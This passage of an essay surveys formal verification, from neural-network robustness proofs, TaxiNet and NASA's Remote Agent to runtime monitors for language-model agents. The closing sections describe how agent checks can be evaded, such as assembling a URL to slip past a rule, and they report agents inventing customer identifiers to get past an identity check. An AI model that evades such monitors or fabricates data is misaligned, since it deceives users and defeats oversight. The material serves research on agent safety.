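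*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that formal methods so far work only for small networks, but suggests that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. The progress on ACAS Xu gives this some support, though the results on transformers suggest that faster computers alone will not be enough. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually not designed to answer every question. They should still never prove anything false, but they may often fail to reach a verdict.

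In recent work, the largest language model with reported results of this kind is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2 would still choose the same next token (a word or part of a word) after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because they rely on an estimate of the possible error, which the method doubles as a precaution. When the safety factor was smaller, sampling showed that some certificates were wrong. Even a strict proof would cover only one token, while an agent may produce thousands before it acts, and each one becomes part of the input for the next.

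*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result about much smaller transformers, which were trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. It gives lower bounds on how often they are right across all possible inputs, not just in the neighbourhood of one example. The proofs were possible because the correct answer is easy to define, which isn't true of most tasks people give a language model.

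The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which soon becomes impractical as the list of numbers grows. A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the weights produce the answer, so that one argument can cover many inputs. Such an explanation would do for a network what the Ames group's simplified model did for the executive. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But the explanations never matched the weights perfectly. The remaining differences had no pattern a proof could use, so the proof had to assume the worst case for each one, and these allowances added up from step to step.

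## Specifying what a network should perceive or say

However powerful a verifier is, somebody has to specify the property it checks. For the Remote Agent, most of the terms needed were already in the program. The executive had a lock table and a database entry for "camera on", so the Ames group could write □(broken → ◇informed) and show which variables each term referred to. Properties of the collision-avoidance networks were almost as easy to specify, because the networks' five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Specifying what a pedestrian-detection network should do is harder, because its inputs are the brightness values of many thousands of pixels and none of its variables is labelled "pedestrian".

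Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* how to specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. An exact specification would have to define which possible images show a person, and anyone who could write that definition would have little need for the network. They suspect that such specifications may be impossible for tasks that resemble the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Judging whether advice is harmful is probably such a task.

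They suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" doesn't specify what any network should perceive. It has a definite meaning during verification because the engineers' model of the road contains the true position of every object. But to prove that the car meets the requirement, the engineers still have to specify how the network's outputs relate to those positions.

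### What local robustness leaves out

Most researchers verify local robustness instead. For a network f and a given picture x, the formula is:

∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x)

Here ε is the largest change allowed. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) explains that this formula still applies to images and text, for which a full specification is often impractical.

The formula requires the network to give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture satisfies it. Researchers therefore usually start from pictures that the network classifies correctly. They can't require robustness around every picture, because a series of changes smaller than ε can turn any picture into any other, and the network would have to give all of them the same answer. So someone has to choose the pictures, and the proofs don't cover a scene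 that differs from all of them by more than ε.

That leaves out a great deal. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that the regions they could verify around known pictures were too small to include the test pictures. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its meaning. Rotating a picture can alter most of its pixels without changing the scene, while adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning with a single word. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls finding the right properties one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed.

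The verification competition's standard language for writing these requirements can express little more than limits on one network's inputs and outputs. CAISAR accepts richer requirements, for example that two networks never differ by more than 0.125 for any input between 0 and 1. It combines the networks and the comparison into a single larger network, which an ordinary verifier can then check. This is useful, but the requirements still describe numerical inputs and outputs. Alberti and colleagues also warn that software often rescales inputs before they reach the network, and the standard language does not record this. An engineer can therefore prove a requirement in the wrong units.

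### Replacing a network with its error rates

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. It takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight on. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines how likely the aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Both limits apply to the aircraft's position and heading on the taxiway, so neither requires a definition of what a centre line looks like.

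They took the camera and the network out of the model and put a table in their place:

1. They divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which they knew the true position, and counted how often it reported each band.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities and entered these in a model of the closed loop, along with simple models of the controller and the aircraft.
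4. PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, calculated the chance of breaking each limit within a given number of steps.

For the heading, the table looks like this:

| True heading | Pictures | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

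Two steps of the published model can be worked through by hand. If the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, there is a 26.6% chance that the controller turns it right by mistake, nearly always because TaxiNet reports that it is heading left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right, and the chance of another right turn, which would break the 35-degree limit, is 3.7%. The chance of both turns happening is therefore about 1%, and an initial left turn adds almost nothing to the chance of breaking the limit. This is not an estimate for a real aircraft, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways.

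PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The calculation depends on the size of the table, not the size of the network, so it avoids the difficulty verifiers have with large networks.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, using rules they extracted from TaxiNet's internal values. The rules indicate when TaxiNet is likely to be wrong by more than a metre or 5 degrees. If a picture triggers one of them, the system takes another picture, and after too many failures it stops. About 82% of the pictures passed, and TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all pictures. In the two-step example, the guard lowers the chance of breaking the limit from 1% to about 0.4%.

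All of this assumes that the test pictures represent what the camera will see on the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this strong assumption explicitly. Their model also draws a new error at every step, independently of the previous picture. But a real camera photographs nearly the same scene a moment later, so a shadow that causes one TaxiNet error will probably cause another. The failure in the example takes two similar errors in a row, so the true risk could well be higher than the model's estimate. The guard has the same weakness, since a second picture of the same shadow may be no better.

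Lighting also affects TaxiNet's accuracy. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate tables for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet got both position and heading right for 964 bright pictures and reported one particular wrong heading for 44. In the dark, the figures were 499 and 621. A table that averaged the two would be wrong in both conditions. Engineers can keep a separate table for each condition, but only if they have thought of that condition and collected pictures of it.

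Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of pictures, though this method could not get past four steps in two hours. The intervals do not account for errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 pictures, but a true error rate of 0.14% would still produce no such mistakes about one time in twenty.

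Even so, the table is a convincing replacement for the missing specification, because engineers can find an aircraft's true position with a tape measure and there are only a few bands to distinguish.

### Repairing a network without breaking it

SPIN's error traces from the executive led to particular lines of code. A counterexample for a network shows an input and a wrong output, but no faulty line. The usual remedy is to retrain the network with more examples, which changes weights that it also uses for other inputs. Earlier proofs and measurements apply only to the old weights. After retraining TaxiNet, engineers would have to run all the pictures through it again and rebuild the table, although they could keep their models of the controller and the aircraft.

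*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) offers a more controlled method. Engineers list the inputs the network handled wrongly, set the limits that the output must satisfy for each, and choose a layer to change. The program makes two copies of the network's weights, one to determine how each unit reacts and one to compute the output. If only the chosen layer of the second copy changes, the output changes in proportion, so linear programming can find the smallest change that satisfies every limit. If no change to that layer would work, the program reports this.

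A toy network shows what the guarantee leaves open:

y = w₁ × ReLU(x) + w₂ × ReLU(−x)

Both weights start at 1, so y is 0.5 when x is 0.5. Suppose y should be at most 0.4 for that input. The smallest repair lowers w₁ to 0.8. That fixes the listed input, but it also lowers y from 1 to 0.8 when x is 1 and changes the output for every other positive x. The outputs for negative inputs stay the same only because they depend on the other weight. In a large network, very different inputs share most of their weights, so a small change to the weights can change the outputs for inputs that nobody listed.

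*DeepProv* (2025) gives some idea of the size of these effects. It traces how a network's units influence one another and then alters selected units. One network for reading handwritten digits read only 3.5% of pictures correctly when a standard attack had deliberately distorted them. Repair raised this to 73.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 97.7% to 97.0%. Most engineers would accept that trade, but at least seven ordinary pictures in every thousand went from right to wrong, or more if others went from wrong to right. Repairing a single layer against a different attack cut accuracy on ordinary pictures to 87.5%.

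Engineers could use CAISAR's comparison of two networks to try to prove that the repaired network stays close to the old one everywhere outside the region they meant to change. This seems feasible for a network with five inputs, but a network that takes camera images as input would run into the limits of today's verifiers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to get formal guarantees for much more capable systems. It has the same components as ordinary verification: a world model that describes the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

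In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds correctly objects that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verifiers can handle, but the proposal does not depend on verifying them. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, agrees that direct proofs about transformers are unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper checks it before the solution can take effect, much as a safety kernel checks commands.

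The guarantee then depends on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model the threats that matter most. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, engineers would have to simulate about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson adds that the Perseverance rover's landing software had formal guarantees, but only about bugs in the code. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions.

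Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. Her reply answers Dickson's example better than it answers the general worry. On Earth Observing-1, a model that allowed for any delay of up to ten seconds would have been true, but too vague to prove that an eight-second picture starts on time. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, whose first author also helped write the 2024 proposal, had already warned that overly permissive models of city traffic would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

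Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. At most, this shows that such a model could exist inside the AI, where people might not be able to read it. Their stronger point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, and somebody still has to find out what ε is. Hatfield-Dodds is referring to this difficulty when he says the proposal has just moved the problem "around a bit".

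The specification is harder still for some uses, as the proposal itself admits. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and on countless facts about their lives, and people disagree about borderline cases. One alternative is to require that the system never gives advice it believes to be harmful:

□(B harmful → ¬advise)

In the rescue robot that Fisher and colleagues verified, B referred to an entry in a list. A language model has no such list, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that extracting its beliefs is difficult. They also consider letting a neural network decide what counts as harm, inside a specification otherwise written in logic. The proof would then be only as reliable as that network, and a capable system searching for outputs that pass might find the cases where the network is mistaken.

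Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems, where engineers can specify which states are unacceptable. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes much of what people now use AI for. One commenter on her essay complains that advocates stress closed domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when discussing why it matters.

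Critics have sometimes overstated what the proposal promises. Dickson describes its supporters as expecting failure rates of 0%. But the proposal allows the specification to contain probabilities, as Agustín Martínez Suñé replied, so a guarantee can be a bound on the risk.

The premise about the verifier has held up best. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought that major help with the whole task would come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. AI has since improved quickly at writing proofs. ARIA, a British government research agency, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that grew out of these ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the agency cancelled a strand that would have trained special models for the work because he expected ordinary models to acquire many of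 the necessary abilities soon.

Better provers have not supplied the other two parts. Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director by May 2026, the date of its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. In the plan, she expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The plan also lists as unsolved Dickson's objection that the recipient of a proof needs some reason to believe it describes the machine in front of them.

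The programme was originally meant to demonstrate AI with guarantees in physical settings and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of physical applications and is funding eight cybersecurity projects instead, while the first-round projects run to completion. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method. The new focus has a good precedent, since formally verified software has withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But engineers already have the vocabulary to specify what software should do. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its cybersecurity projects will provide little evidence about whether engineers can write an adequate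 world model for a hospital or a city street.

### Looking for the names inside the network

If a network has learned to recognise pedestrians, some of its internal values must differ when one is in view. Interpretability researchers try to find such differences and work out what they mean. If they succeeded completely, engineers could write specifications in terms of what the network has detected. Engineers could even convert what it has learned into ordinary code, as Dalrymple and colleagues have suggested.

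Geng and colleagues tried a simple version with handwritten digits. For each digit, they recorded which units were usually on and which were usually off. The specification requires the network to classify every input with the pattern for "seven" as a seven. This covers far more inputs than a small region around one picture, and the patterns fitted 84% of the data. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that patterns with fewer units can cover even more, because an input has fewer conditions to meet.

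These patterns are names for states of the network, and they are linked to the world only statistically. If a smudge produces the pattern for "seven", the network may classify it as a seven and still satisfy the specification. Like a monitor that relies on the network's output, the specification would probably not apply when the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used internal values more cautiously in TaxiNet's guard. They assumed only that some of the values coincided with large errors, not that they knew what the values meant. The improvement was modest, but engineers can see from the test pictures how far they can trust the rules.

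Recent results do not yet go much further. *DeepProv* found units worth changing, but the side effects of its repairs suggest that those units also had other functions. The 2026 certificates for GPT-2 are a form of local robustness, so they do not show that the model chooses a good token. The short proofs by Gross and colleagues do refer to correct answers, but only for a toy task.

Researchers could apply the procedure used for TaxiNet's guard to harmful advice. They would look for values inside the network that occur with answers people have labelled as harmful, then measure how often those values are misleading. Unlike TaxiNet's labels, these would come from people who disagree about what is harmful, and no physical measurement could settle the disagreement.

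## Certification, funding and the research communities

Technical limits are much of the reason the older methods did not carry over to learned systems, but management, funding and certification rules also mattered. Even for symbolic agents, NASA never made formal verification a routine part of approving software for flight.

### An optional check on an experiment

Havelund and colleagues describe the formal verification work on the Remote Agent before its flight as feasibility studies. The process that cleared the agent to fly relied on conventional testing. Because the agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software. The developers valued SPIN's results, but the agent could have flown without them.

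Formal checking also could not help the change board, which turned down late fixes because there was too little time to retest everything. A model checker that read the program directly might have rechecked some of the fixes within hours. The Ames group had no such tool for Lisp, so it would have had to translate each new version by hand.

Ron Garret, who led the development of the executive, remembers the formal work as much stronger than this. In *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview with Bell, he says that he designed the executive's programming language to make deadlocks impossible, and that the team had a formal proof. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs. An engineer Garret had hired could not get one task to work that way, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, which allowed the 1999 deadlock. Garret blames himself for not making the restriction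 clear.

The code that Havelund and colleagues published supports part of Garret's account. It refers to the event counter with a double colon, which Lisp programmers use to reach the internal parts of a package. But Havelund and colleagues mention no such proof, and their study had found errors in the language's core services. Garret may remember their study as proving more than it did. If there was a proof, the person writing the code never learned its main assumption.

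### After the flight

At first the flight seemed likely to help both autonomy and verification. Nayak and colleagues believed the flight had made NASA's missions more willing to use autonomous systems, and they called the deadlock a strong reason for research on formal verification. Blank (1999), in *Agencies' plans for robotic explorers hit high gear*, reported that $20 million to $30 million of NASA's $200 million information technology budget was going into AI. Kenneth Ford, a director at Ames, expected the amount to increase.

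In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, the abstract of a talk, Garret (2012) calls Remote Agent's flight "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" and the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since. He told Bell that the problems were more managerial than technical. Four teams from three institutions built the agent, and nobody was in charge of putting the parts together. He also admits that he offended experienced spacecraft engineers.

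The choice of Lisp made things worse. The blog Lemonodor (2002) quotes Garret's recollection that everyone knew the mission's budget and schedule were impossibly tight. When the work fell behind, an engineer told a review hearing of more than 100 people that Lisp was the main cause. The project then reduced the agent from the spacecraft's main flight software to a short experiment. According to Garret, this more or less ended the use of Lisp at JPL.

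Garret is a good witness to the disputes because he took part in them, but he also had a stake in them, and his memory of the flight is unreliable. He told Bell that the team freed the stuck agent and let it continue the scenario. Nayak and colleagues, who wrote their account in the same year as the flight, say that the team stopped the run and flew a new one three days later. Garret's claim about later missions is also too broad. By 2005, an onboard planner was running the routine operations of Earth Observing-1, though that satellite was in Earth orbit, not deep space.

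Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, give a less personal explanation. Even a cheap Mars mission cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and NASA had lost both of its 1998 Mars Surveyor spacecraft although their systems were fairly simple. Managers therefore preferred systems that had already flown successfully. They were slow to accept even MAPGEN, a planning program that stayed on the ground and helped people prepare each day's work for two Mars rovers. Validating it was one of the main obstacles. Careful testing eventually satisfied the mission team, but Brat and Jonsson thought a better process was needed. They also admit that research on verifying such systems had so far "yielded little practical results".

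NASA had just funded work to change that. In January 2005, a team led by the Universities Space Research Association won $13.65 million for the "verification and validation of autonomy software", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *USRA consortium wins NASA software grant* (2005). Brat and Jonsson worked for the same association, and their paper probably describes the plans for this project.

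The funding did not last. That October, an internal NASA memo from Forehand (2005) listed "Verification and Validation for Autonomous Systems" among 51 external projects recommended for termination. This was almost certainly the same project, since the titles are so similar. Ending it would free $2.9 million in the 2006 budget year.

According to the memo, NASA made the cuts because it wanted its next crewed spacecraft to fly by 2012 instead of 2014, and was moving $785 million from research and technology in a single year to pay for it. NASA also cut work on electric thrusters, solar panels and heat shields, so the cuts are weak evidence about the quality of the verification work. SpaceRef's *Further Details Emerge Regarding NASA's Cancellation of Human and Robotic Technology (H&RT)* lists 51 in-house projects, 29 of them cancelled. The related work that NASA kept includes a $9.9 million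 project on reliable software under Holzmann, the author of SPIN, and a smaller study of automated mission operations under Muscettola, one of the Remote Agent's developers.

The funding cut is well documented, but its effect on learned systems is conjecture. Brat and Jonsson planned to verify planners, executives and the device controllers beneath them, mainly through model checking, static analysis, separate checks of components and automatic code generation. With full funding, they might have made symbolic agents easier to approve, and more such agents might have flown. But the plan would not have helped anyone specify what a neural network should detect in an image.

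### Java PathFinder leaves the agents behind

Java PathFinder, the Ames group's best-known tool, had moved away from autonomous agents even before the cuts. Havelund and Visser explain that they chose Java because they wanted an object-oriented language with many users. Lisp had too few users, and NASA had abandoned it for future missions. But NASA wrote most of its software in C and hardly used Java, so the group had to justify the tool by arguing that Java was good for trying out ideas and might become the language of the future.

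The first version could handle Java programs of up to about 2,000 lines, but not Java's standard library, which most programs use. The second version runs compiled Java on its own virtual machine, so it covers the whole language. The group tested it on a Java version of the code behind the 1999 deadlock. An exhaustive search ran out of memory, but a search that favoured states with many blocked tasks found the deadlock within seconds.

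More than 100 organisations registered to use the second version of Java PathFinder (JPF) after the group put it online in February 2001. The tool won a NASA award in 2003, and NASA says it was built because existing techniques for certifying flight software fell short. It became open source in 2005. By then it was a general tool for Java programs, and Google Summer of Code's *The JPF team* lists Android and distributed systems among its subjects. This shift was natural because the errors that SPIN had found in the Remote Agent were in ordinary concurrent code. The shift also happened years before neural networks came to dominate AI, so their success cannot have drawn the tool away from agents.

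### Tracing requirements to code

Aircraft makers had a more immediate use for model checking than NASA's mission managers did. In 1998, Honeywell asked the Ames group for help with DEOS, an operating system that lets several aircraft programs share one computer. DEOS has to guarantee each program its share of processor time, and testing had missed an error in the code that did this. Honeywell selected 1,500 of the system's 10,000 lines, including the error, but did not tell the group what or where it was. The group found it with SPIN in three person-months, most of which went into modeling the environment in which DEOS runs. Honeywell then set up its own model-checking team.

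Honeywell was worried about the testing that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for critical flight software, because a program can pass it and still fail when two tasks run in a particular order. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program may raise the panels that help slow an aircraft after landing only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn.

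This measure is part of the evidence required under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software. Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests miss some code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. A 2011 supplement lets engineers replace some of the tests with formal analysis, which gave formal methods an official role in aviation that they did not have on the Remote Agent.

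A neural network can pass these checks without anyone learning whether it works. Its code multiplies, adds and compares each sum with zero. In the earlier toy network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a single test with x = 1 covers both outcomes of that comparison, because one unit receives 1 and the other −1. The test would cover the code just as completely if the weights were different and the answers wrong. Tracing also fails, because engineers cannot link one weight to "detect other aircraft" when the network uses the same weight for many purposes. They can link the code that multiplies and adds to a requirement to run the network.

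In 2002, Mackall and colleagues accepted ordinary code tests for the software that runs a neural network, but set out separate checks for the network's design and training. They also wanted verifiers to confirm that the weights did not change while being loaded into the aircraft.

Regulators later began to write rules along similar lines. In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked developers to justify their training data and training process as well as their code. The guidance covers only networks whose weights stay fixed in service, so the F-15's second network, which learned in flight, would not qualify. In a roadmap published the same year, the FAA also distinguished systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. A joint group from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, has been working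 on a standard for learned software since 2019.

The older rules are a documented obstacle to putting neural networks in critical aircraft systems, partly because engineers cannot say what each group of weights is for. If they could, they could trace requirements to weights much as they do to code. Changing the rules makes other kinds of evidence acceptable, but somebody still has to show that the training data include the situations that matter.

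### People who worked on both

Records from Ames show contact between the people who verified symbolic agents and those who worked on neural networks. The Automated Software Engineering group, which had checked the Remote Agent's executive in 1997, also helped produce the 2002 report on neural networks. The named contributors were different, but one of them, Johann Schumann, later worked on both subjects. He helped develop the tool that estimated the uncertainty of the F-15's network. Schumann and Visser (2006), in *Autonomy Software*, surveyed NASA researchers about the difficulties of verifying autonomous systems. Visser had worked on the Remote Agent study and led the development of Java PathFinder. Schumann and He (2020), in *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, were still writing about gaps in the assurance of such systems.

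Corina Păsăreanu's career connects the two periods even more directly. Brat and Jonsson relied on her research into checking a system's components separately, a method they wanted to apply to planners. She also worked on an extension of Java PathFinder that, according to NASA, performs symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs. She was the first author of the 2023 TaxiNet study, which also divided a system into parts. Klaus Havelund is a weaker example because he moved from model checking to monitoring logs, which does not involve a network's weights.

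Some of the people who verified neural networks knew the older methods very well. Clark Barrett and David Dill, who later co-wrote the Reluplex paper, had helped write the Stanford Validity Checker, a program that decides whether logical formulas are always true. The Ames group used it to simplify the Remote Agent's code automatically.

All of these people came from verification, so their careers do not show whether the researchers who designed and trained networks used the older work. Those researchers had at least one opportunity to learn about it, when Brat and Jonsson presented their plans for verifying planners at the 2005 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. But sharing a conference is weak evidence of influence, and counting citations of the older work in machine-learning papers would be a better test.

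## Checks on language-model agents: plans, tool calls and the surrounding code

Engineers cannot yet verify the weights of a language model, but they can check its output. A plan, a rover command or a request to use a tool is text in a fixed format, so a program can check it before the agent acts, much as Feather and Smith's database queries checked the Remote Agent's plans. The harness around the model is ordinary code, so a model checker can search it too. Language-model agents therefore share some of the features that made symbolic agents checkable, but they lack the written rules behind each plan.

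### A route across Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Human drivers normally plan these routes. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and to lay out a path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which the rover's team already used.

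The engineers ran these commands through a simulated rover that tracked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

The engineers simulated and reviewed Claude's routes but did not prove them safe. The 500,000 variables indicate how detailed the simulated rover was, not how many situations the engineers tried. A simulation also depends on its map of the ground, and here people with better pictures had to improve the route. Two successful drives are weak evidence about how often such routes would fail. But the engineers could use their existing checks, because Claude's output was in the same format as a human driver's.

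### Plans that pass a model checker

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, went further and used SPIN to check missions for farm robots:

1. One copy of Claude turns a request in plain English into a mission, written in a format with a fixed set of robot actions.
2. A second copy turns the same request into a temporal logic formula, without seeing the mission.
3. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. If they don't, the second copy tries again.
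4. An ordinary program translates the mission into PROMELA, and SPIN checks it against the formula. If SPIN finds a violation, the first copy rewrites the mission.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each. In 63 of the 70 attempts, the mission passed SPIN and did what the user wanted. Eleven missions succeeded every time, while two with vague wording each succeeded only twice.

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. Claude had the field's dimensions, but the planned mission would still have taken the robot outside it. This appears to be the same mission that is listed with five successes out of five. SPIN had checked only that the robot would do the right tasks in the right order. Zuzuárregui and Carpin used a kind of formula that leaves out the "always" operator, so it cannot directly express the requirement that the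 robot always stay inside the field. A program could have caught the mistake by comparing 300 with 285, but nobody had written that requirement down.

In that system, an ordinary program translated the plan for the model checker. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) left the translation to the language model. GPT-5 read a plan in English and wrote a formal model of it and the requirement. NuSMV, a successor to SMV, then checked the model against the requirement. The verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, not counting the 6.9% of cases that produced no verdict. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6% of the time. Using the model checker made the results worse, presumably because GPT-5 made mistakes in the translation. Some formal models also passed the check without fully matching the plan.

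*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. In one test it cites, GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but with the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Those numbers are out of date, since GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o in Ramani and colleagues' test. But the farm robot example shows that newer models can still write a valid formula that omits what matters.

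Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to tasks with hundreds of actions. Checking a complete plan of several hundred actions against a set of rules would not be hard, but most agents never produce such a plan. They choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so engineers have to check the actions one at a time.

### Rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* is a small language for such checks. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this rule for an agent that can send money:

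```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The harness applies the rule whenever the model requests a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is not a family member, the harness pauses and asks the user. Other rules stop the agent, run a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider. Somebody has to write the code behind "is_to_family_member", which here could just look up a name in a list.

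Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs programs, giving it 750 risky instructions. They report that the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. According to their table, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw it had been told to include. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They also already knew these risks when they wrote the rules, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has listed.

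For household robots, the rules reduced hazardous actions to zero in all ten categories, such as fire and electric shock. They also lowered the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Like a safety kernel, such a rule works only if every call goes through the check and the check is correct. Looking up a recipient in a list is fairly dependable, more so than judging a program from its text. For example, one AgentSpec rule is meant to detect code that fetches a page from a website outside an approved list and then prints the page. A program that assembles the address from several pieces might evade it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the code would be more accurate.

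Some checks can be almost exact. In an example from *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a program checks a file-search command before it runs, confirming that the search tool is installed, that the command is well formed and that the tool accepts every option in it. The program sometimes rejects a valid command, but the agent can recover from that more easily than from a command that fails unnoticed. These checks cannot show whether the agent is searching the right files.

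### Harm spread over several calls

Suppose an agent may read confidential files and may also send emails. Each call is acceptable by itself, but reading a file and then emailing its contents to a stranger is not. A rule about the whole run can forbid the combination:

□(read_secret → □¬send_outside)

A rule might forbid an agent from sending anything outside the company after the agent has read a confidential file. A monitor can enforce this by recording whether the agent has read such a file. A missing call can also cause harm. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two runs that end with the same answer, one in which the agent looked up the evidence and one in which it looked up nothing. Only a rule that covers the earlier calls can distinguish the two runs.

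*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies an existing temporal-logic monitor to recorded runs, including 483 attacks that each consist of several calls. It points out that temporal rules can only be tested on recordings that contain the relevant history. A monitor needs the same history in operation. If the log shows that the agent sent an email but not where the text came from, the monitor has to either block every email sent after the agent reads a confidential file or risk letting the file's contents leak.

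An agent can still fail the user's task when a verifier blocks its forbidden actions. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. It reports that a verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. The agents rarely recovered after the verifier blocked an action, and they often invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check.

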